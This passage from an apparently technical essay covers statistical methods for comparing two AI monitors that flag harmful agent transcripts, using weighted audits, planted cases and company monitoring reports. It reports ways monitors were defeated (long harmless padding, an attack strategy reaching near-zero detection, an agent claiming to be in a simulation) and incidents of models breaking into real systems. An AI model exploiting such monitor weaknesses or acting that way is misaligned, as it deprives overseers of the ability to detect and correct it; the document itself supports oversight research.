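Explanations can also bias reviewers' labels if only one monitor provides them. A transcript monitor can quote the passage it flagged, while a probe may give only a score. In a transcript millions of tokens long, a reviewer might find the harm only because of the quotation. Suppose monitors A and B each catch 30 harmful transcripts that the other misses, but only A explains its flags. If reviewers miss a fifth of the harmful transcripts when they have no explanation, they will credit A with 30 catches and B with only 24. The team could hide all explanations, but reviewers would then miss more harm. A separate tool that highlights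 suspicious passages in every transcript, whichever monitor flagged it, may be better.

Hiding the monitors' verdicts from reviewers works better if the team also mixes in some cases where the monitors agree. If reviewers receive only disagreements, they know that exactly one monitor flagged each transcript, and with experience they may guess which one. Adding 50 transcripts that both monitors flagged and 50 that both cleared, in random order, makes guessing harder. At half an hour per transcript, the extra reading takes 50 hours.

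Many teams will want to use a language model as the adjudicator because it costs far less than a person. Laboratories faced a similar choice with their resolvers. The CDC describes evaluations in which the manufacturer resolved disagreements with a second amplification test. This test worked the same way as the one under evaluation but used different primers, the short sequences that determine which genetic material the test copies. Two such tests can be wrong for the same reason, for example if somebody mislabeled the specimen. Evaluations with these resolvers reported specificities above 99.0% to 99.5%. Studies that used culture as the standard, or an antibody test as the resolver, reported 94.1% to 99.5%. The studies differed in other ways too, so the type of resolver may not explain the whole gap.

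The choice of judge can reverse the result of a comparison between monitors. Suppose a model judge labels the 700 disagreements, and its only mistakes are to repeat 20% of one monitor's errors, perhaps because both come from the same base model.

| Judge | A-only cases labeled harmful | B-only cases labeled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 60 | 30 |
| Repeats 20% of A's errors | 148 | 24 |
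| Repeats 20% of B's errors | 48 | 64 |

A seems to catch six times as many of these harmful transcripts as B when the judge is related to A, but fewer than B when the judge is related to B. An overlap of 20% is not especially high, since two of the language-model judges that Yang tested each missed about half of the actions that the other missed. Choosing a judge from a third developer may help, but models from different developers also share errors. Before relying on a judge, a team should compare the judge's labels with human labels on separate samples of A-only and B-only cases, because a judge with 90% overall accuracy could still make many more mistakes in favor of one monitor than the other.

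### When to label a case twice

Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that a limited budget for finding the more accurate of two classifiers is usually better spent on a single label for each of a larger number of cases than on labels from several people for each case. Taking the majority view of several labels is nonetheless a common way to reduce errors.

By a rough calculation, a fixed number of labels compares the monitors more reliably when each case gets one label instead of three. If 20% of labels are wrong, the more accurate monitor's apparent lead shrinks to 60% of its true size, because each wrong label credits the wrong monitor. With three independent labels per case, the majority is wrong only 10.4% of the time, and the apparent lead is 79% of its true size. But the same number of labels then covers only a third as many cases, which makes the random error in the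 lead about 1.73 times as large. The lead is therefore about 30% larger relative to its random error with single labels. Even when labels are barely better than guesses, a majority vote of three increases the apparent lead by at most half, which isn't enough to make up for the smaller sample.

The theorem applies to accuracy. If reviewers mislabel harmful and benign cases at the same rate, the measured lead shrinks, but the same monitor stays ahead on average. When the monitors are compared on misses, wrong labels can favor the one that flags more. Labeling more cases doesn't correct this, but getting second labels does. The team doesn't need a second label for every disagreement, because the main problem is benign transcripts that reviewers labeled harmful.

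Suppose a second reviewer rereads only the disagreements that the first reviewer labeled harmful, without knowing the first label or either monitor's verdict, and the team counts a transcript as harmful only if both reviewers label it harmful. In the example with 30 real catches for each monitor, the second reviewer would reread about 88 transcripts, mixed with some others to hide the first label. If each reviewer mislabels 5% of transcripts and their errors are independent, A's apparent catches fall from 50.5 to 28.2 and B's from 37 to 27.5, so the monitors correctly appear almost equal. The team loses a few real catches, about the same number from each monitor. If both reviewers tend to misread the same ambiguous transcripts, some of A's false lead will remain.

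The team has to apply this rule to both monitors' catches. If it hoped to adopt B and reread only the A-only cases labeled harmful, because those count against B, it would end up with about 28 catches for A and 37 for B. B would appear to catch more harm, even though the two monitors catch it equally well.

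## Audits that sample the cases on which monitors agree

To estimate h00, the number of shared misses, without assuming how the monitors' errors are related, the team has to read some of the 99,000 transcripts that both monitors cleared.

The FDA's 2007 guidance describes a design for medical tests that fits this problem. The laboratory uses the reference standard on every patient for whom the two tests disagree and on a random sample of those for whom they agree. It can then estimate sensitivity and specificity, and their variances, but not with the usual formulas, which treat the checked patients as if they were all the patients. The FDA warns that using those formulas here gives biased estimates.

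### Weighting each label by its chance of selection

Suppose the team has labeled all 1,000 transcripts that either monitor flagged, and draws 3,000 at random from the 99,000 that both cleared. Reviewers find that 8 of the 3,000 are harmful. Each cleared transcript had a 1 in 33 chance of selection, so each of the 8 represents 33, and the estimate of h00 is 8 × 33 = 264.

Each labeled case counts as the inverse of its chance of selection, the same weighting that corrects for unequal sampling of the disagreements. Let π be the probability that the team selects a case, and let y be 1 if the case is harmful and 0 if it is benign. Then

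estimated number of harmful cases = Σ y/π, over all labeled cases

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator adds 1/π for each harmful case the team labeled, where π is the probability that the case was chosen for labeling. It is unbiased because each harmful case adds 1/π with probability π and 0 otherwise, so it contributes 1 on average. Harmful cases that the team was certain to label have π = 1 and count once.

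For a random sample of m agreed-clear cases, of which a share p turn out to be harmful, the variance of the estimate is

n00² × (1 − m/n00) × p(1 − p)/m

With m = 3,000 and p = 8/3,000, the standard error is about 92. A symmetric interval is unreliable with only eight finds, so the exact Poisson interval for a count of 8, which is 3.5 to 15.8, is a better choice. Multiplying its endpoints by 33 gives 114 to 520 shared misses.

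| | Without weights | With weights | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR of A | 89% | 51% | 35% to 68% |
| TPR of B | 80% | 45% | 32% to 61% |
| FNR of B − FNR of A | 8.9 points | 5.1 points | 3.5 to 6.8 points |
| FNR of B / FNR of A | 1.8 | 1.10 | 1.05 to 1.21 |

These intervals apply to this batch, in which the other three groups are fully labeled. The column without weights counts the 8 shared misses as only 8, which is the mistake the FDA warns about and makes both monitors look far better than they are.

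The team should sample the two kinds of agreement separately. If it drew 1,000 transcripts from all 99,300 agreed cases, both monitors would have flagged only about three of them. Reading all 300 transcripts that both monitors flagged would take only 150 hours. Reading a random 100 of them would give an h11 estimate of about 240 ± 19, which is enough to place the relative TPR between 1.10 and 1.12 and the relative FPR between 2.1 and 2.3. The same effort on agreed-clear transcripts would provide much less information.

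### Samples that turn up no harm

If a share p of the cases that both monitors cleared are harmful, the chance that a random sample of m contains no harmful cases is about (1 − p)^m. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/m. A team that reads a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from 99,000 such cases and finds none harmful can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.3% of the 99,000, or 297 cases, are harmful.

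| Agreed-clear transcripts read, none harmful | Hours | Upper limit on shared misses | Lower limit on A's TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 990 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 297 | 48% |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 99 | 70% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 30 | 83% |

Finding no harmful transcripts in 500 hours of reading would not rule out 270 shared misses, the number at which A catches only half of the harm. It would be some evidence against 270, since a sample of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing no harmful transcripts if there are 20 shared misses and a 6% chance if there are 270. Finding exactly one would tell reviewers almost nothing about which number is right, because that result has a probability of 17% with 20 shared misses and 18% with 270.

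The limit also assumes that reviewers notice all the harm they read. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, correct for this by dividing by the reviewer's sensitivity, the share of flaws the reviewer detects. They calculate that a person who notices 80% of flaws must read about 75 transcripts without finding one to show that fewer than 5% of transcripts have a flaw. An automated scanner that detects half of flaws must read about 120. If the reviewers in the running example notice 80% of harm and find none in 1,000 transcripts, the limit rises from 297 shared misses to about 370.

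Wrongly labeling benign transcripts as harmful distorts the estimate more than overlooking harmful ones. If reviewers make this mistake on 0.5% of benign transcripts, a sample of 1,000 will contain about five false finds. Each counts 99 times in the estimate, so the team will estimate about 495 shared misses even if there are none. A second reviewer should therefore check every transcript that both monitors cleared but the first reviewer labeled harmful. There will be only a handful to check.

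### Reading more of the likelier cases

Monitors that compute scores give the team a way to look for shared misses where they are more likely. The team can divide the agreed-clear transcripts into strata by score, take a random sample from each, and add up the estimates. For a fixed number of labels, the variance is smallest when the sample from each stratum is proportional to

(cases in the stratum) × √(p(1 − p))

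where p is the share of harmful cases in that stratum. If transcripts in some strata take longer to read, the team divides this by the square root of the cost per transcript. It has to guess p in advance, but a bad guess only makes the estimate less precise, because the weights keep it unbiased.

Suppose there are 270 shared misses, and most of them have scores just below the thresholds.

| Score | Transcripts | Shared misses | Best use of 1,000 labels |
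|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 150 | 124 |
| Middle | 9,000 | 90 | 310 |
| Low | 89,000 | 30 | 566 |

The standard error of the estimate is 90, compared with 162 for a simple random sample of 1,000. A simple random sample would need about 3,200 labels to reach 90. Dividing the labels equally among the three strata would give a standard error of 103, so the exact allocation matters little.

But if the scores are unrelated to shared misses, so that the 270 shared misses are spread evenly, this allocation has a standard error of 196, which is worse than simple random sampling. That could easily happen with well-hidden misconduct, which both monitors may score close to zero. Stratifying also improves the estimate more than it lowers the guaranteed upper limit on shared misses. Reviewers will probably find nothing in the low stratum, but even if all 566 transcripts sampled there are clean,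 the stratum could still contain about 470 shared misses.

A third monitor can serve the same purpose as the scores, and will serve it better if it is a different kind of monitor from A and B. Suppose monitor C flags 500 of the 99,000 transcripts, including 90 of the 270 shared misses. Reviewers would find harm in 18% of C's flags, compared with 0.27% of a random sample. To estimate h00 as precisely as possible with 1,000 labels, the team should read 44 of C's flags and 956 of the other 98,500 transcripts, where most of the uncertainty is. Reading all 500 flags would establish that A and B share at least 90 misses, which lowers the upper limit on A's TPR from 91% to 71%, but it would leave only 500 labels for the rest.

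A related method uses C's output as a prediction for every transcript and uses the human labels only to correct it. If q is the predicted probability that a case is harmful, then

estimated shared misses = Σ q, over all agreed-clear cases, + Σ (y − q)/π, over the labeled ones

The second sum corrects for any bias in the predictions, so the estimate is right on average however bad C is. The estimate's precision depends on how close q is to y. The next table gives the standard errors for 1,000 labels when there are 270 shared misses and C flags 500 transcripts.

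| Use of C | C catches a third of the shared misses | C catches nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it and sample at random | 162 | 162 |
| Random sample, with C's verdicts as predictions (q = 1 or 0) | 240 | 167 |
| Random sample, with q set to the true share of harm among C's flags and among the rest | 158 | 122 |
| Read all 500 flags and 500 other transcripts | 188 | 73 |
| Best split between flags and other transcripts | 138 | 58 |

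Using C's raw verdicts as predictions makes the estimate worse here, because C's errors outnumber the shared misses. Converting the verdicts into realistic probabilities fixes this but improves the estimate only slightly. When harm is rare, C is more useful for choosing which cases to read than for adjusting the estimate afterwards. The number of harmful cases C misses also matters much more than the number of false alarms it raises.

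### No case with a zero chance

If the team skips the low-scoring transcripts altogether, its labels cannot show how many shared misses those transcripts contain. In the example with three strata, the team could read the 10,000 highest-scoring transcripts, find 240 shared misses, and undercount the total by only 30. But it would not know the error was that small, because its labels would be the same whether the other 89,000 transcripts contained no shared misses or several thousand. Weighting cannot correct for this, since a case with no chance of selection has π = 0, which leaves its weight, 1/π, undefined.

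Each case's chance of being sampled, π, also has to be known, so reviewers can't swap a very long transcript for a shorter one. The safest procedure is to draw the sample by computer, record π for every case, and label as unclear any transcript that nobody managed to read, instead of replacing it.

Anthropic ran into the problem of unseen cases in 2026, when it looked for cybersecurity tests in which its models had broken into real systems. It had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts from runs that it believed could have had internet access, and disclosed three incidents in July. The search had missed a set of transcripts from other runs that turned out to have internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This turned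 up the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

A random audit of the 472 million unflagged transcripts would add very little to this. Reading 3,000 and finding nothing would still be consistent with about 472,000 harmful ones. For events this rare, the better argument is that an incident can't happen without leaving the sign that the scan looks for. If a model can't attack an outside system without an address appearing in its transcript, the team can safely leave transcripts without addresses unread. Few kinds of harm always leave such a clear sign. An agent can misreport its results, for example, without leaving any particular string in the transcript.

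### Planted cases

Because random samples contain so little harm, many teams write or generate harmful transcripts, add them to the traffic, and count how many the monitor flags. Planting a hundred cases takes far less work than finding a hundred real ones, and the labels of planted cases are certain. With two monitors, the team can also count the planted cases that both miss.

The result applies only to the kinds of harm the team planted. Pramod and colleagues tested one language-model monitor, which read the whole conversation so far, on two kinds of constructed attack. They measured the probability that it would score a random harmful transcript above a random benign one. The probability was 0.96 for attacks in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, but 0.52, barely better than guessing, for attacks in which a tool's output contains malicious instructions. A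 team that planted only the first kind of attack would have concluded that the monitor was excellent.

Anthropic's own tests vary just as widely. In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists how often one of its monitors flagged transcripts in various constructed or collected sets.

| Test set | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behavior | 100% |
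| A benchmark of hard cases | 87% |
| The same cases after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | 63% |
| The same, with another 200,000 harmless tokens afterwards | 32% |
| The best attack strategy found by a METR staff member | About 0% |

Anthropic points out that the 32% is less relevant to its own traffic, because it runs the monitor many times over each transcript. Still, no single number in this table is the monitor's overall TPR, which is an average over kinds of harm, weighted by how common each kind is in real traffic. If a monitor catches 95% of blatant cases and 30% of hidden ones, its TPR is 62% when the two are equally common and 36% when nine-tenths are hidden. Planted cases can measure the catch rate for each kind, but the team needs labels on real traffic to learn how common each kind is.

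Realistic test cases are also hard to build. Mohl and colleagues built test runs in which an AI agent could see the answer to its task, to check whether scanners would notice the leak. The agents often ignored the answer and did the work honestly, and sometimes failed. When the researchers told agents to make the leak visible, for instance by announcing it, the scanners almost always flagged the run, but the researchers considered such cases much less realistic.

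A team can also use planted cases to measure how much harm its reviewers notice, and realism matters somewhat less for this use. The team mixes some into the sample of agreed-clear transcripts without telling the reviewers which ones. If the reviewers catch 16 of 20, they probably notice about 80% of harm of that kind. The team needs this rate to correct the limit it calculates from a sample in which reviewers found no harm.

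### Two audits with weighted samples

Mohl and colleagues carried out one of the few published audits of AI transcripts that sampled both flagged and unflagged cases and weighted the results. They used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as scanners to look for four kinds of flaw in tests of AI agents, such as answers that the agent could look up or tools that didn't work. For each test, they aimed to have people review 25 transcripts that a scanner had flagged and 25 that it hadn't. People reviewed 742 transcripts in total.

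The weights lowered GPT-5.4's estimated sensitivity to ambiguous answer formats from 70% to 25%. It had caught 14 of the 20 real flaws in the transcripts that people reviewed. But that sample contained far too many flagged transcripts, so each flaw it had missed represented many more in the full set.

The researchers wanted 100 confirmed flaws of each kind, enough to measure a sensitivity near 50% to within about 10 percentage points. Even after reading extra flagged transcripts, they found only 62 of one kind and 20, 19 and 10 of the others. These small counts made the confidence intervals wide. For example, GPT-5.4's sensitivity for broken tools was 74%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 100%.

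Because both scanners judged the same transcripts, this audit also measures how often they miss the same cases. The researchers report the sensitivity of a combined scanner that flags a transcript if either scanner does, so it misses only the cases that both miss.

| Flaw | Missed by GPT-5.4 | Missed by Sonnet 4.6 | Missed by both | Missed by both if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer accessible to the agent | 30% | 58% | 25% | 17% |
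| Ambiguous answer format | 75% | 55% | 39% | 41% |
| Task open to guessing | 7% | 56% | 7% | 4% |
| Broken tools | 26% | 83% | 22% | 22% |

The scanners look close to independent on two kinds of flaw and correlated on the other two, but the audit is too small to confirm this. The 39% for ambiguous formats is based on four transcripts, and its 95% interval runs from 11% to 60%. Reviewers also saw the scanners' output, which may have made them more likely to agree with it and overlook the same flaws. In the running example, a team that wanted to estimate h00 with a few hundred labels would have the same difficulty, and the harm it was looking for would be much rarer.

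An audit outside AI safety shows how well the same design can work under easier conditions. *Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) estimated how many police reports of car crashes in Texas mention a pregnant person. A keyword search of 5,018,079 reports flagged 6,840, and a language model confirmed 5,333 of these. To find reports the keywords had missed, the model also read 499,306 of the unflagged reports, about a tenth. People who couldn't see the model's answers then labeled a sample in which each report had a known chance of selection. Based on their labels, the model's weighted sensitivity was 99.9%. The final estimate was 5,467 reports, with a 95% interval from 5,306 to 5,577.

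The interval is narrow because a machine labeled half a million unflagged reports, which no human team could have done. A safety team could use the same method by having a strong model read a large random sample of the transcripts that both monitors cleared, and having people check its verdicts. But a mention of pregnancy is easy to recognize, and the model that labeled the reports almost never missed one. A model that reads agent transcripts will miss some harm, probably including some of what A and B missed. The people checking it would have to find those misses among the transcripts that all three cleared, which is the same sampling problem, though on a smaller scale if the model is good.

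### What AI companies report

Companies that monitor their own AI agents face the same problem. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), by the research organization GovAI, examines what they publish about offline monitoring, in which a model reads transcripts after the agent has acted and passes suspicious ones to people. GovAI knows of only two companies that have published anything about it, Anthropic and OpenAI, and concludes that outsiders can't judge how well the monitoring works from what has been published.

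OpenAI reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that we learn little from this if employees catch only obvious misbehavior. Suppose there are 600 harmful transcripts, 100 of them obvious. The monitor catches all of the obvious ones and 200 of the other 500, so its TPR is 50%. If employees report 20 transcripts, all obvious, the monitor will have flagged all 20. If employees had instead found the 20 by reading transcripts at random, the monitor's TPR would very likely be above 86%.

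OpenAI's other published evidence comes from planted cases. According to IT Brief UK, the company said that its latest monitor performed perfectly on tests in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but that these tests are easier for the monitor than real deployments in several ways.

Anthropic's April update gives more detail, including the sampling rates that an auditor would need to calculate weights. It describes one monitor that reads a random 25% of exchanges in which a common type of coding agent takes an action, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and 0.02% of everything. These rates apply to single exchanges, so the chance that the monitor reads at least one exchange in a run of k exchanges is 1 − (1 − r)^k, where r is the sampling rate. For a run of ten exchanges, this is 94% at a rate of 25%, but only 2% at a rate of 0.2%. An estimate of how many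 runs contain harm has to use this chance rather than r.

Anthropic's later risk report, from August 2026, gives similar rates. According to a summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), the cyber incidents that led the company to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic that the monitor samples at 0.2%. At the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had expanded offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

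GovAI mainly criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer, since later filters can discard them. Anthropic's April update includes one small test of the second stage of its pipeline, which drops 95% of what the first stage flags. When the company added five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic, the second stage passed on four, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 99%. Anthropic also says that it regularly changes the filters without measuring how this affects the share of harm they catch. It reports that the pipeline failed to pass on two real incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, although the first stage had flagged both.

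A team comparing two monitors should therefore count a case as flagged only if it reaches a person. If a later filter removes all of monitor B's extra flags, labeling the first-stage disagreements will show a difference that doesn't exist in practice.

Anthropic's researchers read about 50 trajectories a week from this pipeline. Because the pipeline selects the most concerning ones, reading them shows how often its alarms are right but not what it misses. For the company's monitoring of training runs and its automated behavior tests, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose at random or by other methods that don't depend on a model's score. They reported that they didn't see many important misses. If 40 transcripts were chosen at random and none was harmful, the true rate of harmful transcripts could still be as high as 7%. Adding ten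 random unflagged transcripts to the weekly 50 would give 520 random transcripts a year, lowering that limit to about 0.6% if reviewers found none harmful.

Retrospective reviews have the same gap. For eleven months, Anthropic's data-labeling contractors used its models with the bioweapon filters switched off, over about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company afterwards ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human message and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from deliberate safety testing, and the company found no worrying misuse in those 62. That result depends on Sonnet 5 having missed very little, which reviewers can't determine by checking only the transcripts it flagged.

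Real incidents found by other means are the most realistic test cases, but there are few of them. When Anthropic replayed the three main incidents from its cybersecurity tests, the classifiers that block dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two. Two out of three is compatible with any TPR from 9% to 99%. New offline monitors that read the agent's reasoning would have missed one incident, because the agent repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated this as true. An AI auditor reading a random sample could make the same mistake, so people should read at least part of that sample.

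### Dividing a fixed number of labels

The best use of a limited number of labels depends on what the team wants to claim. The table gives reasonable plans for the running example with at most 2,000 labels (1,000 hours of reading).

| Claim | Disagreements | Agreed-flagged | Agreed-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which monitor catches more harm, or costs less | 700, and second labels for the 90 harmful ones | 0 | 0 |
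| Relative TPR and relative FPR | 700 | 100 | 0 |
| F1 ranking | 700 | 300 | 250 |
| Size of the FNR difference | 700 | 100 | 1,200 |
| TPR of one monitor, and nothing else | 85 | 43 | 1,872 |

For the first two claims, a team with time left over should label disagreements from another month's traffic, because the uncertainty about which monitor will catch more in future comes mainly from the small number of harmful disagreements.

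The F1 ranking is easy to check by random sampling. B has the higher F1 unless the monitors share more than 1,870 misses, or 1.9% of the agreed-clear transcripts. If reviewers read 250 of these transcripts at random and find at most one that is harmful, the team can be 95% confident that the number of shared misses, h00, is below 1,870. If there are 270 shared misses, the sample has an 85% chance of meeting that condition.

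The size of the FNR difference is 30/H, so uncertainty in the numerator limits how much a more precise H can help. As an estimate for future traffic, A's lead of 30 has a standard error of 9.5, or 32%. If there are 270 shared misses, labeling 1,000 cases that both monitors cleared measures H to within about 27%, or 15% if the scores are as informative as in the example with three strata. Reducing the error in H much further would hardly improve the estimate of the FNR difference until the team also has more harmful disagreements.

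To estimate A's TPR as precisely as possible when it is near 50%, the plan in the table's last row puts about 94% of the labels on transcripts that both monitors cleared and only a few on disagreements. Most teams also want to compare the monitors, so a better plan for them is to label every transcript that either monitor flags and use the other 1,000 labels on a stratified sample of the transcripts that both cleared. If the scores are informative, this gives a standard error of about 7.5 points for A's TPR, compared with 10 points for the plan in the last row, and still allows the full comparison.

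A team can also reuse the labels from a random audit when it later considers replacing B with a new monitor. Changing monitors doesn't alter the chance with which each transcript was selected, so the team can run the new monitor on the same transcripts and keep the labels' old weights. It can also spread the reading over time. A team that reads 250 agreed-clear transcripts a month will have read 3,000 after a year. If none is harmful, the upper limit on shared misses falls to about 99 per 100,000 transcripts, provided that the monitors, their thresholds and the traffic have stayed much the same.
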